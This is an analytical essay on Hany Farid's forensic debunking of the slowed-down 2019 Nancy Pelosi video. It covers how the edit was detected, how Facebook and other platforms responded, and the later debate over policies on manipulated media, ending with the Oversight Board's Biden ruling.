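# Hany Farid on cheapfakes and the slowed-down Nancy Pelosi video

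## How the Pelosi video was made and how Farid showed it was altered

On 22 May 2019 a Facebook page called Politics WatchDog posted a three-minute video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives. Someone had slowed down real footage of her, so she seemed to slur her words as if drunk. The edit needed no artificial intelligence and very little skill, yet the clip had more than two million views within days. Hany Farid, a computer scientist then at the University of California, Berkeley, analysed it for several news organisations that week. He argued that crude edits of this kind mislead the public at least as much as fakes made with AI. He criticised Facebook, first for leaving the video up and later for a rule that banned only AI-made fakes.

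Farid works in digital forensics, using computation and mathematics to find out whether an image, a recording or a video has been altered. He taught at Dartmouth College from 1999 to 2019 and then spent seven years at Berkeley. Dartmouth's *Hany Farid* (2013), a directory page updated in July 2026, lists him as a professor there again. Dartmouth's *Hany Farid Awarded McGuire Prize for Digital Forensics Work* (2026) highlights PhotoDNA, a tool he built that internet companies use to recognise known images of child sexual abuse. His lab had worked with Facebook on deepfakes, according to a Washington Post line in the Counter Extremism Project's *Facebook bans deepfakes, but new policy may not cover controversial Pelosi video* (2020). In 2022, three years after the Pelosi video, he co-founded GetReal Security, which sells tools for detecting AI-made fakes. He is its chief science officer and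 joined its board when it announced $17.5 million in new funding (GetReal Security, 2025). The company makes its money from worry about deepfakes, so it gives him no obvious motive for saying that crude fakes are the larger problem.

### Deepfakes, cheapfakes and miscaptioning

A deepfake is an image, audio clip or video generated or altered with machine learning, often to show a person saying or doing something they never did. A cheapfake is misleading media made without AI, by changing the speed of real footage, cutting it, splicing it or relabelling it. Journalists and researchers also call cheapfakes "shallowfakes", and Adams (2019) calls them "dumbfakes" in *Deepfake videos pose a threat, but ‘dumbfakes’ may be worse*. Miscaptioning means presenting unaltered footage with a false date, place or description. Farid (2022), in *Creating, Using, Misusing, and Detecting Deep Fakes*, calls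 miscaptioned media "misattribution fakes" and lists them alongside cheapfakes, while other writers treat them as a kind of cheapfake.

Britt Paris and Joan Donovan, two researchers affiliated with the institute Data & Society, usually get credit for the term "cheap fakes". They set it out at length in *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes* (Paris and Donovan, 2019), published on 18 September 2019, almost four months after the Pelosi video, but the word was already in use. On 29 May, Chesney, Citron and Jurecic (2019) wrote in *About That Pelosi Video* that people "now sometimes" spoke of cheapfakes or shallowfakes. MIT's *Slowing down footage* lists a Slate article of 12 June in which Donovan and Paris applied the word to the Pelosi clip. Their research began before the clip appeared. In a December 2018 talk, Paris described a collection of 50 manipulated videos, not all of them made with AI, and said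 she hoped to publish the following April (Paris, 2018, *Britt Paris on media manipulation and the audiovisual fake*).

 Deepfakes, she told the audience, were one small category in a much broader field.

In *Deepfakes and cheap fakes*, Paris and Donovan place methods of audiovisual manipulation on one spectrum. Deepfakes are at one end because they needed the most computing power and the fewest people could make them. Photoshop, changes of speed, lookalikes and relabelled footage come further along, and some of these need no software at all. The ordering fits 2019 better than 2026, when generative AI lets almost anyone produce a convincing fake. Their point that relabelled footage is hard for forensic tools to catch, because it has "no pixels out of order", still holds. They cite a video that people in rural India passed off as evidence of child kidnapping, which led to violence. The slowed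 Pelosi video was easier to detect, since the editor had changed the footage itself and the unedited version was public.

### The edit

Pelosi was speaking on stage with Neera Tanden, president of the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, at the event recorded in the think tank's *CAP Ideas 2019*. That morning President Trump had walked out of a meeting with her about infrastructure. On stage she said that his refusal to cooperate with congressional investigations amounted to a cover-up. C-SPAN, the public-affairs broadcaster, put its recording online, and the Politics WatchDog excerpt starts 6 minutes and 2 seconds into it, according to The Washington Post's *Faked Nancy Pelosi videos, slowed to make her appear drunk* (2019). The Politics WatchDog page introduced her to its followers as "drunk as a skunk". Reporters could not establish who made the edit.

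The Post's journalists and outside researchers estimated that the footage had been slowed to about 75 percent of its original speed. At that speed, each of Pelosi's vowels and pauses lasts a third longer. Listeners take such drawn-out speech as a sign of drunkenness or illness.

Slowing a video can change what viewers see in it even when nobody hides the slowing. Paris gave the example of the Los Angeles police officers who beat Rodney King in 1991. At their trial the defence played the video of the beating in slow motion, which made King's involuntary movements look to some like attempts to get up. A juror who voted to acquit said that the slow version "made all the difference".

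Slowing the video also lowered the pitch of Pelosi's voice, because stretching sound waves lowers every frequency in the same proportion. At 75 percent speed, a voice at 200 Hz falls to 150 Hz. There are twelve semitones to each doubling of frequency, so this is a drop of about five semitones (12 × log₂ 0.75 ≈ −5), and Pelosi would have sounded like a tape running slow. To restore her normal pitch, the editor had to raise every frequency by a third (150 × 4/3 = 200).

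The Post thought that the editor had probably corrected the pitch of Pelosi's voice, as did Farid in an interview with Nichols (2019), *After doctored Pelosi video, expert warns of unchecked ‘misinformation campaigns’*. Duke, in *Video Does NOT Show House Speaker Pelosi Drunk As A Skunk*, a fact check for the site Lead Stories, wrote that the slowing had left her pitch unchanged. This describes the same result, because slowed audio keeps its original pitch only if something compensates for the slowing. Ordinary editing programs can slow audio and correct its pitch in one step, as video players do when a viewer picks a slower playback speed.

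Pulse Uganda, in *Distorted videos of Nancy Pelosi spread on Facebook and twitter*, reprinted a New York Times report in which Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist at the State University of New York at Albany, said the low frequencies in the video's audio had been boosted. This doesn't fit neatly with the pitch correction, which may have fallen a little short, or the editor may have adjusted the sound in some further way.

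### Checking the clip against the original

A forensic analyst often has only the suspect file and must search it for traces of tampering, but the Pelosi clip could be compared with the original video. The words, gestures and camera angle match, while the timing differs. Pelosi cannot have given the same answers with the same movements twice at two speeds, so one video must be an altered copy of the other. To find the copy's speed, anyone can pick two moments that appear in both videos and divide the time between them in the original by the time between them in the copy. If the result stays near 0.75 from start to finish, someone has slowed the whole clip evenly.

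The comparison alone does not show which version was altered, but other evidence does. Axios' *Altered Pelosi video spreading on social media* (2019) pointed out that news organisations had shared their own clips of the speech, in which Pelosi talks at an ordinary pace. Journalists at the Associated Press (2019) compared the video side by side with the C-SPAN footage and reached the same conclusion, and colleagues who had monitored the event said she was coherent throughout. Farid told the Post there was "no question" that someone had slowed the video, and he directed people to the C-SPAN recording so that they could hear for themselves.

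The Future of Privacy Forum's *Digital Deep Fakes* points out that the same edit would be harder to disprove, and could do more damage, if the target were someone less prominent than Pelosi whom no broadcaster had filmed.

### "To 75 percent" or "by 75 percent"

The published accounts disagree about how much the editor slowed the video. The Post said it was slowed *to* about 75 percent of its original speed. Farid told Nichols in an interview that it was slowed *by* about 75 percent, and the Associated Press reported the same figure from him. He told CNN, whose report ran as FOX6's *Fake 'Drunk Pelosi' videos spread on social media* (2019), that he calculated the figure as "almost 75%". Vice's *Trump and his supporters are hyping a doctored video of Nancy Pelosi* stated the "by" version as fact. Taken literally, slowing a video by 75 percent leaves it running at a quarter of its original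 speed rather than three-quarters.

| | Slowed *to* 75% | Slowed *by* 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Three seconds of speech last | 4 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Fall in pitch without correction | about 5 semitones | 24 semitones (two octaves) |
| A 200 Hz voice becomes | 150 Hz | 50 Hz |
| Original speech in a three-minute clip | 2 min 15 s | 45 s |

The version in the right-hand column would not pass for drunken speech. Duke put the slowdown at about 25 percent, which agrees with the Post, but he relied on the Post's analysis, so his figure is not fully independent. The better evidence is Farid's own statement, in his 2022 article, that the makers of a pair of Pelosi videos had slowed the original footage "by 25%". In the 2019 quotations, "by" and "to" seem to have been mixed up, which has no bearing on whether the video was fake.

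### How far it spread

When the Post published its first report on 23 May, the Politics WatchDog post had 1.4 million views, 32,000 shares and 16,000 comments, some of which called Pelosi "a babbling mess". KTVU's *Manipulated videos of Nancy Pelosi edited to falsely depict her as drunk* soon reported 1.8 million views. The post had almost 2.5 million views by the morning of 24 May and 2.8 million by 27 May. By then YouTube had removed copies of the video, but Facebook had left it up.

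So half of those views came after a national newspaper had exposed the edit, and some of the later viewers must have come because of the exposure. Chesney and colleagues report that Biz Stone, a co-founder of Twitter, said only 300 people there had watched the video before the press began to cover it. The counts also don't measure how many viewers believed what they heard.

Rudy Giuliani, Trump's personal lawyer, apparently believed the clip was real. On the evening of 23 May, hours after the Post's story, he shared it on Twitter and asked what was wrong with Pelosi, whose speech pattern he called "bizarre". He later deleted the tweet. He told the Times that he had not known the clip was doctored and asked where he could have gone to check, though he could have used C-SPAN's website.

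### The Fox Business compilation and the Acosta clip

Trump shared a different video that night, and people often confuse the two. It came from *Lou Dobbs Tonight* on Fox Business, which had strung together the moments where Pelosi stumbled or repeated herself in a 20-minute news conference on 23 May. Trump's caption said she "stammers" through the news conference. Fox Business replied to criticism by saying, correctly, that it had not slowed her speech.

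Farid called this compilation of stumbles "in some ways a lower-tech fake" than the slowed clip. He thought it less deceptive in one respect, because viewers can see the cuts and would not mistake it for continuous speech. But he considered it unfair, because an editor could make a similar reel of anyone who speaks in public as much as Pelosi does. In Associations Now's *Tech Memo Don't Get Faked Out* (2020), Paris describes a harsher form of the technique called "clipping", in which an editor cuts a speech into snippets and rejoins them so that the words lose their context. A side-by-side comparison with the original is less decisive against a compilation than against a slowed clip, because every stumble really happened and the comparison can only show how much fluent speech the editors left out.

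The slowed video reminded Farid of a clip from November 2018, when a White House intern tried to take a microphone from the CNN reporter Jim Acosta during a press conference. Sarah Sanders, the press secretary, tweeted a version of the footage in which Acosta's arm seems to come down hard on the intern's, and the White House used the incident to justify revoking his press pass. Chesney and colleagues say that the clip's maker, a contributor to the conspiracy site Infowars, sped up the key moment. According to Paris, someone had first converted C-SPAN's video into a GIF, a short silent animation, and the conversion dropped frames, which made the movement look choppier and more forceful. The Infowars contributor then edited the GIF back into the C-SPAN footage, and published a view of his editing software to show that he had done nothing wrong. On Paris's account, some of the distortion may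 have been accidental, though she still thought the missing sound pointed to an intent to deceive. Unaltered recordings soon made the distortion clear. CNN sued, and after two weeks the White House returned Acosta's pass.

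## What Farid said the video showed, and how Facebook defended itself

On the day The Washington Post exposed the Pelosi video, Farid called it "striking" that such a simple edit could be so effective. He said deepfakes posed a real threat, but this low-tech fake pointed to a larger threat from misinformation campaigns, because "too many of us are willing to believe the worst" of people we disagree with.

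Farid set out the argument more fully the next day, in his interview with Nichols. He said the main problem was "the delivery mechanism", meaning social media. Almost anyone could now make a fake, crude or sophisticated, and reach millions of people through YouTube, Facebook or Twitter. He said those companies were doing very little about it, and that the public helped fakes spread by commenting and sharing before thinking. He called the combination a "perfect storm" and said people would be relatively safer if any one part of it were missing.

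Rudy Giuliani's explanation of why he shared the clip fits Farid's point about a willing audience. Harwell (2019) reported in *Facebook acknowledges Pelosi video is faked but declines to delete it* that Giuliani had watched Pelosi for several weeks and already thought she was "talking funny". But this is one man's account, and Farid had no measure of how many viewers believed what they heard.

In July, Farid told Beatrice Dupuy and Barbara Ortutay of the Associated Press that the video was "a canary in a coal mine" for the 2020 election. He said people were still willing to believe the fake even though they could easily find the original footage. He asked how the public and Facebook would cope with more complex fakes if they could not get this one right.

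His remark about the original footage counts against one of the remedies he had offered in May. He had suggested that political campaigns record their candidates with an app that cryptographically signs each video during recording, so that anyone can later check whether it is authentic. A trustworthy original of Pelosi's speech was already on C-SPAN's website, and the fake spread anyway. Signed recordings would help more at events that no broadcaster films.

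### What the platforms did in May 2019

YouTube said on the afternoon of 23 May that it had removed the videos because they broke its "clear policies". Arab News' *Facebook isn’t deleting the fake Pelosi video. Should it?* (2019), an Associated Press report, traces the decision to YouTube's rules against spam, deceptive practices and scams. Facebook had a similar rule against using misleading information to gain likes or shares, but apparently chose not to apply it. Twitter declined to comment and left copies of the video up. According to Harwell, its rules allowed inaccurate statements about elected officials unless someone was trying to manipulate an election or suppress votes.

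Facebook left the video up but tried to limit its spread. After two of its outside fact-checkers, Lead Stories and PolitiFact, rated the video false, Facebook downranked it so that fewer people would see it, put links to the fact checks beside it, and added a pop-up for anyone about to share it. Users could still watch, like and share the video as often as they wanted. Facebook told the Post that it had no policy requiring posts to be true.

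Facebook had handled false posts this way since December 2016, according to Poynter (2019), a journalism institute whose fact-checking network sets the standards for the company's partners. Facebook removed a false post only if it also broke another rule, such as the ban on inciting violence.

Monika Bickert, Facebook's vice president for product policy and counterterrorism, defended the decision in an interview with Anderson Cooper on CNN on the evening of 24 May. According to Mediaite's *Anderson Cooper Grills Facebook Exec Over Pelosi Video*, she told him that anyone who saw the video in their feed, shared it or had shared it before was "being alerted that this video is false". She said independent fact-checkers were the right people to decide whether a post was true, and that Facebook sharply cut a post's distribution once they judged it false.

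Cooper asked why Facebook could delete more than three billion fake accounts in six months but not one fake video. Bickert answered that fake accounts broke the community standards, but this didn't explain why the standards allowed the video, which was Cooper's question. Bloomberg's *Facebook says it won’t remove doctored video of Nancy Pelosi* (2019) quotes a better reason she gave elsewhere in the interview. She said Facebook removed misinformation that threatened people's safety, but with "political discourse" it preferred to let people "make an informed choice".

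### Whether Facebook acted too late

Farid told Nichols that it was "just too late" to act once millions of people had seen the video, and that even removing it would be "hardly helpful". Facebook more or less conceded that it had been slow. Axios' *Doctored Pelosi video shows Facebook's challenge ahead of 2020* cites a CNN report that Facebook took 32 hours to respond, and attributes the delay to the time fact-checkers needed to inspect the video. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, gave a different account at the Aspen Ideas Festival on 26 June. Fox News quotes him as saying that the fact-checkers had rated the video within an hour of seeing it, but that Facebook's own systems had taken more than a day to flag it. He called this "an execution mistake".

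Most of the audience for the Politics WatchDog post had come before Facebook's delayed measures could do much. Between the Washington Post's first report on 23 May and its follow-up on 24 May, the video gained about 1.1 million views and 15,000 shares. Over the next five days, it gained fewer than half a million views and little more than 1,000 shares. Downranking may have caused the slowdown, or interest may simply have faded, as it does with most viral posts.

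Bickert's claim that users were learning the video was false also needs qualifying. When an Associated Press reporter tried to share it as a test, the pop-up mentioned "additional reporting" and linked to the fact checks, but did not directly call the video false or misleading. Facebook told Axios it had to be careful with the word "false" because research showed such labels could lead people to share a post more.

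Later experiments give more support to plain warnings. In *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (2024), Cameron Martel and David Rand pooled 21 experiments in which 14,133 participants judged true and false news posts, either with warning labels on many of the false ones or with no labels. On average, the labels cut belief in the false posts by 27.6 percent and willingness to share them by 24.7 percent. Among the participants who trusted fact-checkers least, the reductions were 12.9 and 16.7 percent. Participants were answering survey questions, not scrolling through their own feeds, so the effect on a real platform could be smaller. Still, the results suggest that Facebook could have worded its pop-up more bluntly without the backlash it feared, and that most people who would have believed a false post still believe it when it is labeled.

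A label does nothing for people who saw the post before the label was added. Poynter (2019) counted more than 88,000 reactions, shares and comments on the video by 30 May, compared with about 19,000 on all the fact checks of it combined. This probably understates the correction's reach, since it leaves out newspapers and television. Fact checks also sometimes get more engagement than the false post. The same week, a Turkish fact-checking site's article about a misleading photograph of a politician drew nearly 30,000 engagements, while the false post drew about 1,200.

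### Technology, moderators, policies and will

Farid also told Nichols that the platforms lacked the technology, the human moderators, the policies and, "frankly", the will to deal with such material. His charge about technology is only partly right for this video. Facebook failed to notice the video in the first place, but it had an internal tool that found copies so that the company could downrank them. Farid told Congress in 2020 that the companies could build better technology but had not made it a priority. He said they had become good at removing copyright infringements once the law required it, and at removing pornography because advertisers disliked it.

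After a House hearing on 16 October 2019, Farid quantified Facebook's shortage of moderators in *Additional Questions for the Record*, his written answers to members' questions. He took Facebook's own figure of 30,000 moderators and added a generous 10,000 for other safety staff. With 2.3 billion monthly users, Facebook had roughly one safety worker per 60,000 users. Large American cities employ about one police worker per 200 residents, so Facebook's ratio was, by his estimate, 300 times worse.

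The comparison makes the scale vivid but is loose, because police officers do much besides judging what people say, and moderators have software that filters posts for them. It is also unclear whether more moderators would have changed the outcome for the Pelosi video. They might have flagged it sooner, but they would have followed the same rule and left it up.

Facebook could fairly answer that it had a policy and had followed it, but Farid's real complaint was that the policy was wrong. The best evidence about Facebook's will came from Zuckerberg on 23 October 2019, when he testified to the House Financial Services Committee about the company's planned digital currency. Jennifer Wexton, a Virginia Democrat, asked whether he had been involved in deciding whether to take down the Pelosi video. "Congresswoman, yes," he replied, according to the U.S. House of Representatives transcript. He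 said that the policy was "fairly clear" and blamed the slow fact check on "an operational mistake on our side".

So the decision to leave the video up reached the top of the company, and Facebook could have removed it. That supports Farid, although Zuckerberg was applying a 2016 rule that nobody had written with Pelosi in mind. Zuckerberg also told Wexton that the case had shown that Facebook needed a separate policy on deepfakes. This was an odd conclusion because the video was made without AI, and the policy that followed in January 2020 did not cover the video.

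### Free speech and satire

Nichols asked Farid whether taking down such videos raised a First Amendment issue. Farid said it did not, because the amendment restrains Congress, while YouTube and Facebook are private companies whose users agree to terms of service. He added that both companies ban adult pornography, which the Constitution protects, and nobody complains that this violates their rights.

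This answers the legal objection, but the best case for leaving the video up concerns who should judge political lies. John Samples, a vice president of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made it in Techdirt's *Shallow Fakes* (2019). He called the video a lie and accepted that Facebook had the right to remove it. But he argued that politicians are poor judges because they tend to see criticism of themselves as false, and that a company that removed political lies would end up either fighting powerful politicians such as Pelosi or deferring to them. He concluded that voters should judge, with the help of "more speech", which in this case exposed the edit almost at once.

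Samples admitted that many people ignore corrections, and the engagement counts support this. But his worry about political pressure was realistic. Associated Press' *Pelosi Slams Facebook for Not Removing Altered Video* (2019) reports that on 29 May, Pelosi said she no longer believed Facebook was spreading false information "unwittingly". She was the victim of the video and one of the people with the most influence over any law to regulate Facebook. Republicans were also putting pressure on the company, accusing it of bias against conservatives. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, thought censoring misleading speech on a mass scale would be a "dangerous increase" in the company's editorial power.

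Farid's comparison with pornography is also weaker than it looks, because a moderator can usually recognise pornography by looking at it, while judging a political video requires outside facts and often a guess about its maker's intent. The comparison does show that platforms may ban legal speech and that users will put up with it.

Satire makes that guess difficult. Farid told Nichols that most people would accept the video if its maker had meant it as satire, but he said "this is not The Onion" and that people were using it to smear a politician. David Kaye, the United Nations' expert on free expression, saw that such a judgement is hard to turn into a rule. Techdirt's *This is Silly* (2019) quotes his "homework assignment" to draft a rule that bans the Pelosi video and still protects satire, humour and dissent.

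Two cases from the same months show how hard it was to judge intent. After deleting his tweet, Giuliani described the Pelosi video as a "caricature" of how she already spoke. A pro-Trump video maker who calls himself Carpe Donktum used much the same technique as the Pelosi video when he slowed footage of Joe Biden and spliced two clips so that Biden seemed to say something he had not. He told the Associated Press that his videos were parody and their edits obvious. Asking the person behind a video does not always establish intent either. When The Daily Beast traced the Pelosi clip to a man in the Bronx in June 2019, he denied making it. Zuckerberg also told Wexton that intent is much harder to determine "at scale".

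Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, proposed to Zuckerberg at Aspen that Facebook take down a video if reasonable observers could not know that it was fake, as Pressman (2019) recounts in *Why Mark Zuckerberg’s Not Apologizing For That Fake Nancy Pelosi Video*. This rule would avoid the question of intent, and it would cover the Pelosi video but not obvious parody. It therefore partly meets Kaye's challenge, though someone at Facebook would still have to decide what a reasonable observer can see.

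Zuckerberg replied that people get things wrong and that saying something false to friends should not be against the rules. This is a good reason not to punish users for honest mistakes, but a weaker one for keeping a video that someone had altered and fact-checkers had already rated false. He also argued, in Fox Business' *Mark Zuckerberg says Facebook considering 'deepfake' videos policy*, that nobody can refute a rumour that Facebook has hidden. But journalists had refuted this one with C-SPAN's recording and could have done so without a copy on Facebook.

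### The argument before Congress

Farid's written answers of 2019 covered much more than fake videos. The hearing concerned Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online companies from most liability for what their users post, and Farid wanted modest changes to it. He called the advertising model the "underlying poison" of the internet. He argued that because the services are free, the companies answer to advertisers instead of the public and put views, likes and shares ahead of everything else.

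TechFreedom, a think tank, had told the committee the opposite, that reliance on advertising gives platforms more reason to remove objectionable posts. Farid replied that YouTube had let child predators remain on its service for years and acted only after more than three advertising boycotts led by Disney. His example also supports TechFreedom's argument, since advertisers eventually forced the change. Farid seemed to accept this in June 2020, when he told Congress that ten chief executives could change the platforms' behaviour by withdrawing their advertising.

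The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had warned that changing Section 230 would push some platforms to censor too much because they lacked the resources to review everything. Farid called this kind of slippery-slope argument "lazy" and cited PhotoDNA, a tool he had helped develop in 2008, as a counterexample. He wrote that the foundation and others had predicted then that PhotoDNA would lead platforms to remove other material as well, but that this had not happened.

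PhotoDNA is good evidence that a tool built for a narrow purpose can stay limited to that purpose, but it is weaker evidence about political videos. It finds copies of images that almost everyone agrees should be removed. Finding copies of the Pelosi video was easy, and the whole dispute was about whether Facebook should remove them.

Zuckerberg had said that Facebook did not want to be "the arbiter of truth". In his June 2020 testimony, *Disinformation Online and a Country in Crisis*, Farid replied that this "entirely misses the point", because the issue was amplification rather than removal. He said that platforms' algorithms recommended posts to people who had not looked for them, and promoted outrageous and divisive material because they had learned that it keeps people on the site. The companies could choose to rank trusted information above untrusted information instead. At the hearing,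 transcribed in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *A Country in Crisis* (2024), he called Zuckerberg's position "a bit of a head fake", because Facebook already told its users every day what was relevant.

Over 20 months, Farid and his colleagues collected more than eight million recommendations that YouTube made to viewers of over 1,000 news and information channels, and used a trained classifier to pick out conspiracy videos. These made up almost ten percent of recommendations at their peak in late 2018. The share fell to three percent in June 2019, after YouTube adjusted its algorithm, and then stayed mostly between three and five percent. YouTube could evidently promote conspiracy videos less without deleting them. The study did not measure how many viewers came to believe the conspiracies.

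By this point Farid's position was closer to Facebook's than their quarrel over the Pelosi video suggested. Both preferred changing what people see to deleting posts, and they differed mainly over timing. Facebook let a post spread until a fact-checker rated it false, whereas Farid wanted untrusted sources to rank lower from the start. Politics WatchDog's earlier videos had drawn no more than a few thousand views each, so the page would probably have started near the bottom under his system. Facebook would also have had to decide which sources deserve trust, and Samples's worry about political pressure applies to that decision too. It is unclear how much the change would have affected this video, because users shared it more than 48,000 times and the published counts do not show how many views came from those shares and how many from Facebook's recommendations.

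## Facebook's rule against AI-made fakes and Farid's objection to it

Facebook announced its manipulated media policy on 6 January 2020, less than three months after Zuckerberg told Congress that the Pelosi case had shown the need for a policy on deepfakes. Monika Bickert published the policy two days before she was due to testify to a House panel.

The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facebook announces ban on manipulated media* (2020) lists two conditions that a video had to meet for Facebook to remove it under the rule. First, it had to be altered in ways that an average person would not notice and that would probably make viewers think the person shown "said words that they did not actually say". Second, artificial intelligence or machine learning had to have merged, replaced or superimposed content so that the result looked authentic. The rule exempted parody, satire and videos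 edited "solely to omit or change the order of words". Facebook's other rules, such as those on nudity, voter suppression and hate speech, still applied to all media, however they were made.

The exemption for cuts was large. An editor who deletes the word "not" from a sentence can make a politician appear to say the opposite of what she said, and the policy would have allowed that video.

The slowed Pelosi video met only part of the first condition. Viewers could not easily tell that someone had altered it, but the edit changed only how she sounded, and every word was hers. It also failed the second condition, since nobody had used AI to make it. Critics concentrated on this second failure, but dropping the AI condition would not have been enough to get the video removed. The policy would also have allowed a video that used machine learning to make Pelosi slur her own words.

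Bickert confirmed to the House panel on 8 January that the new policy would not have removed the Pelosi video, Quartz reported. Jan Schakowsky, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, called the policy "wholly inadequate". She asked why it covered only AI edits, and only those that made people appear to say things they hadn't said. Bickert answered that Facebook had other ways to flag such videos, including labeling them as false, according to Next TV's *House Takes Deep Dive into Online Fakes*.

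Hyperallergic's *Critics Say Facebook's Measures to Limit Manipulated Videos Are Insufficient* quotes her blog post's argument for preferring labels, which was that videos removed from Facebook "would still be available elsewhere", whereas a label gave people context. This is a reasonable case for labelling cheapfakes, but it also applies to deepfakes, which Facebook had just promised to remove.

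### Farid's question and the case for acting early

Farid told Quartz that the policy was "too narrowly construed". He said the Pelosi video and a newer clip, edited to suggest that Joe Biden had made racist remarks, were both "at least as misleading" as a deepfake of a leader saying something they never said. He asked why Facebook had focused on deepfakes and not on "the broader issue of intentionally misleading videos".

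Two specialists who spoke to Quartz saw more merit in the policy. Henry Ajder of Deeptrace Labs, which had published a study of deepfakes the year before, said some people had criticised Facebook for responding to a "non-issue". He thought it better to have a policy ready, and to refine it, before deepfakes did damage. Sam Gregory, program director of Witness, a group that helps people use video to defend human rights, also preferred acting early to reacting late, as Facebook had done with other kinds of misinformation. He expected the turning point to come when anyone could use the technology.

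That has since happened, so their case for acting early has held up well. It supports having a rule on deepfakes but doesn't explain why the rule should leave out everything else. Gregory himself said that most of the visual misinformation he had seen in the previous decade was lightly edited or out of context. Facebook could have prepared for deepfakes and dealt with cheapfakes too. A better defence of the narrow rule would be that nobody could write a sensible broad one. A dispute over another Pelosi video a month later gave that defence some support.

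### The speech-tearing video

On 4 February 2020, Pelosi tore up her copy of Trump's State of the Union speech after he finished it. Trump then posted a video of more than five minutes that repeatedly cut from guests he had honoured to Pelosi ripping the pages. According to FactCheck.org's *Trump’s Misleading Post on Pelosi Ripping Up SOTU Address*, the video made her seem to tear up the speech just after he honoured Charles McGee, a retired general and Tuskegee airman. The post had more than 11 million views.

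Pelosi's office asked Facebook and Twitter to take the video down, and both refused. Drew Hammill, her deputy chief of staff, said its makers had designed it to mislead. Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, replied by asking whether Hammill was suggesting that Trump had not made the remarks or that Pelosi had not ripped the speech. In *Video of Pelosi tearing up Trump speech brings renewed attention to ‘cheapfakes’*, Stone told Lerman (2020) that Facebook would have removed the video only if its makers had used more advanced technology and possibly shown Pelosi saying words she had not said. Twitter pointed to a policy of labelling manipulated media, due to start in March.

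The technology journalist Casey Newton sided with the companies in *Why platforms aren’t taking down deceptive political videos*. He argued that Pelosi had torn up the speech on camera so that people would see and discuss it, and that the video reused the same shot so often that the editing was obvious. He thought there was "likely no way" to draw a line that excluded this video but still allowed the sort of political speech broadcast on television every day.

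Newton is persuasive about this video, though perhaps too confident that viewers would understand it. Someone who had not watched the speech could see that the shot repeated and still think Pelosi had torn a page while Trump was honouring the general. But she did tear up the whole speech, including the passages about his guests. The slowed video is different, because Pelosi never slurred her words and the edit is hard to notice. A rule could separate the two based on whether the edit is hidden and whether it shows something that did not happen. Moderators would still have to argue about cases in between, such as the Fox Business reel of Pelosi's stumbles.

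Farid's phrase "intentionally misleading" would not distinguish between them. Hammill believed the speech-tearing video was intentionally misleading, and he may well have been right. Under that wording, Facebook would have had to remove a sitting president's attack on his main opponent in Congress based on a judgement about the president's motives.

### The second slowed video, August 2020

The next test of the policy was much closer to the original case. On 30 July 2020, a Facebook user posted a clip of Pelosi from a 20 May news conference. He wrote that she was "blowed out of her mind" and predicted, "I bet this gets taken down!" The clip had come from TikTok. He told commenters that it was real, and told CBS News that he had found it "somewhere on the interweb" (*Another doctored video of Nancy Pelosi goes viral on Facebook*). He said he supported the president and that Pelosi was "my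 enemy".

Farid compared the clip with the original recording for FactCheck.org and found that someone had slowed it and also spliced it, apparently to make it shorter. He again said it was slowed "by about 75%", presumably meaning *to* 75 percent, as in 2019. *Viral Video Manipulates Pelosi’s Words*, the resulting article, puts her real answer at just under two minutes and the clip at just under one. At three-quarters speed, a minute of video holds only 45 seconds of speech, so the editor had cut well over half of her answer.

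On Sunday 2 August, the fact-checkers at Lead Stories rated the clip "partly false", and Facebook labelled and downranked it. CNN asked the other platforms about the clip the same day, and TikTok, Twitter and YouTube removed it. TikTok's software had already flagged it as spam and limited its reach, but the company deleted it only after CNN asked. It did so under a policy on "synthetic media", which it evidently read as covering crude edits.

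The clip had more than two million views by then, and by Monday users had shared it over 91,000 times, according to *Another fake Pelosi video goes viral on Facebook*, a Washington Post report reprinted in The Day. Facebook took more than two days to label the clip, even longer than in 2019, although it used the same trick on the same politician.

Facebook said the clip did not break its policy. Representative Anna Eshoo (2020), a California Democrat, wrote to Zuckerberg that a "partly false" label was "just not good enough" and urged him to remove the clip.

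Farid told the Post that he didn't understand why Facebook had left the video up. He found it "bizarre" that Facebook had a policy against manipulated media but "very narrowly defines the means" of manipulation that the policy covers. He said the video was clearly manipulated, was not satire or parody, and was "clearly designed to impugn" Pelosi.

### Can Farid's two positions be reconciled?

In August, Facebook downranked the clip, and Farid faulted the company for not removing it. Six weeks earlier, he had told Congress that the real issue was amplification, not removal.

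Farid's two positions are compatible up to a point, because someone can want better ranking for posts in general and removal for a known fake. In June he was talking about how platforms should treat all posts, most of which nobody will ever review, while in August he was talking about one video that experts had already shown to be fake, on a platform that already removed some fakes. Facebook also downranked the video after it had two million views, much later than he had asked for.

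I read Farid's "bizarre" remark as a complaint about inconsistency. If Facebook removes a deepfake because it deceives people, it should not keep an equally deceptive video just because the editor used simpler tools. The logic seems right to me, but it does not establish that Facebook should remove both.

Facebook could equally have become consistent by labelling both instead of removing either. Farid had also conceded in 2019 that removing a video does little good once millions of people have seen it.

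### The Oversight Board and the altered Biden video

The policy was still in force four years later, when the Oversight Board ruled on a cheapfake of Joe Biden. Meta (formerly Facebook, Inc.) funds the Board, which independently reviews the company's content decisions.

In October 2022, Biden went to vote with his adult granddaughter, placed an "I Voted" sticker above her chest where she told him to, and kissed her on the cheek. In May 2023, a Facebook user posted a seven-second version that looped the moment he touched her, so that he seemed to be groping her. The user called him a "sick pedophile" in the caption.

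On 5 February 2024 the Oversight Board agreed with Meta that the post could stay up, because nobody had used AI, the clip showed Biden doing something rather than saying something, and the loop was obvious. But the Board called the policy "incoherent" and "inappropriately focused on how content has been created", and said it should specify the harms it was meant to prevent, such as interference with elections. It wanted the policy to cover audio and depictions of actions, and to treat cheapfakes and deepfakes alike. Michael McConnell, one of the Board's co-chairs, said in its press release that the policy "lets other fake content off the hook".

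The Board agreed with Farid on that point, although it credited the experts it had consulted and public comments, and critics such as Schakowsky had been saying the same since 2020. It disagreed with him about the remedy, advising Meta to label manipulated media that broke no other rule instead of removing it. Under that advice, both the slowed Pelosi videos and a deepfake of her would have stayed up.

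The Board was also wary of downranking, which is close to what Farid had recommended to Congress. It objected that when fact-checkers rated a post false, Meta demoted it without telling users or letting them appeal. Farid was concerned about the people who see a false post, while the Board also considered the person who posted it.

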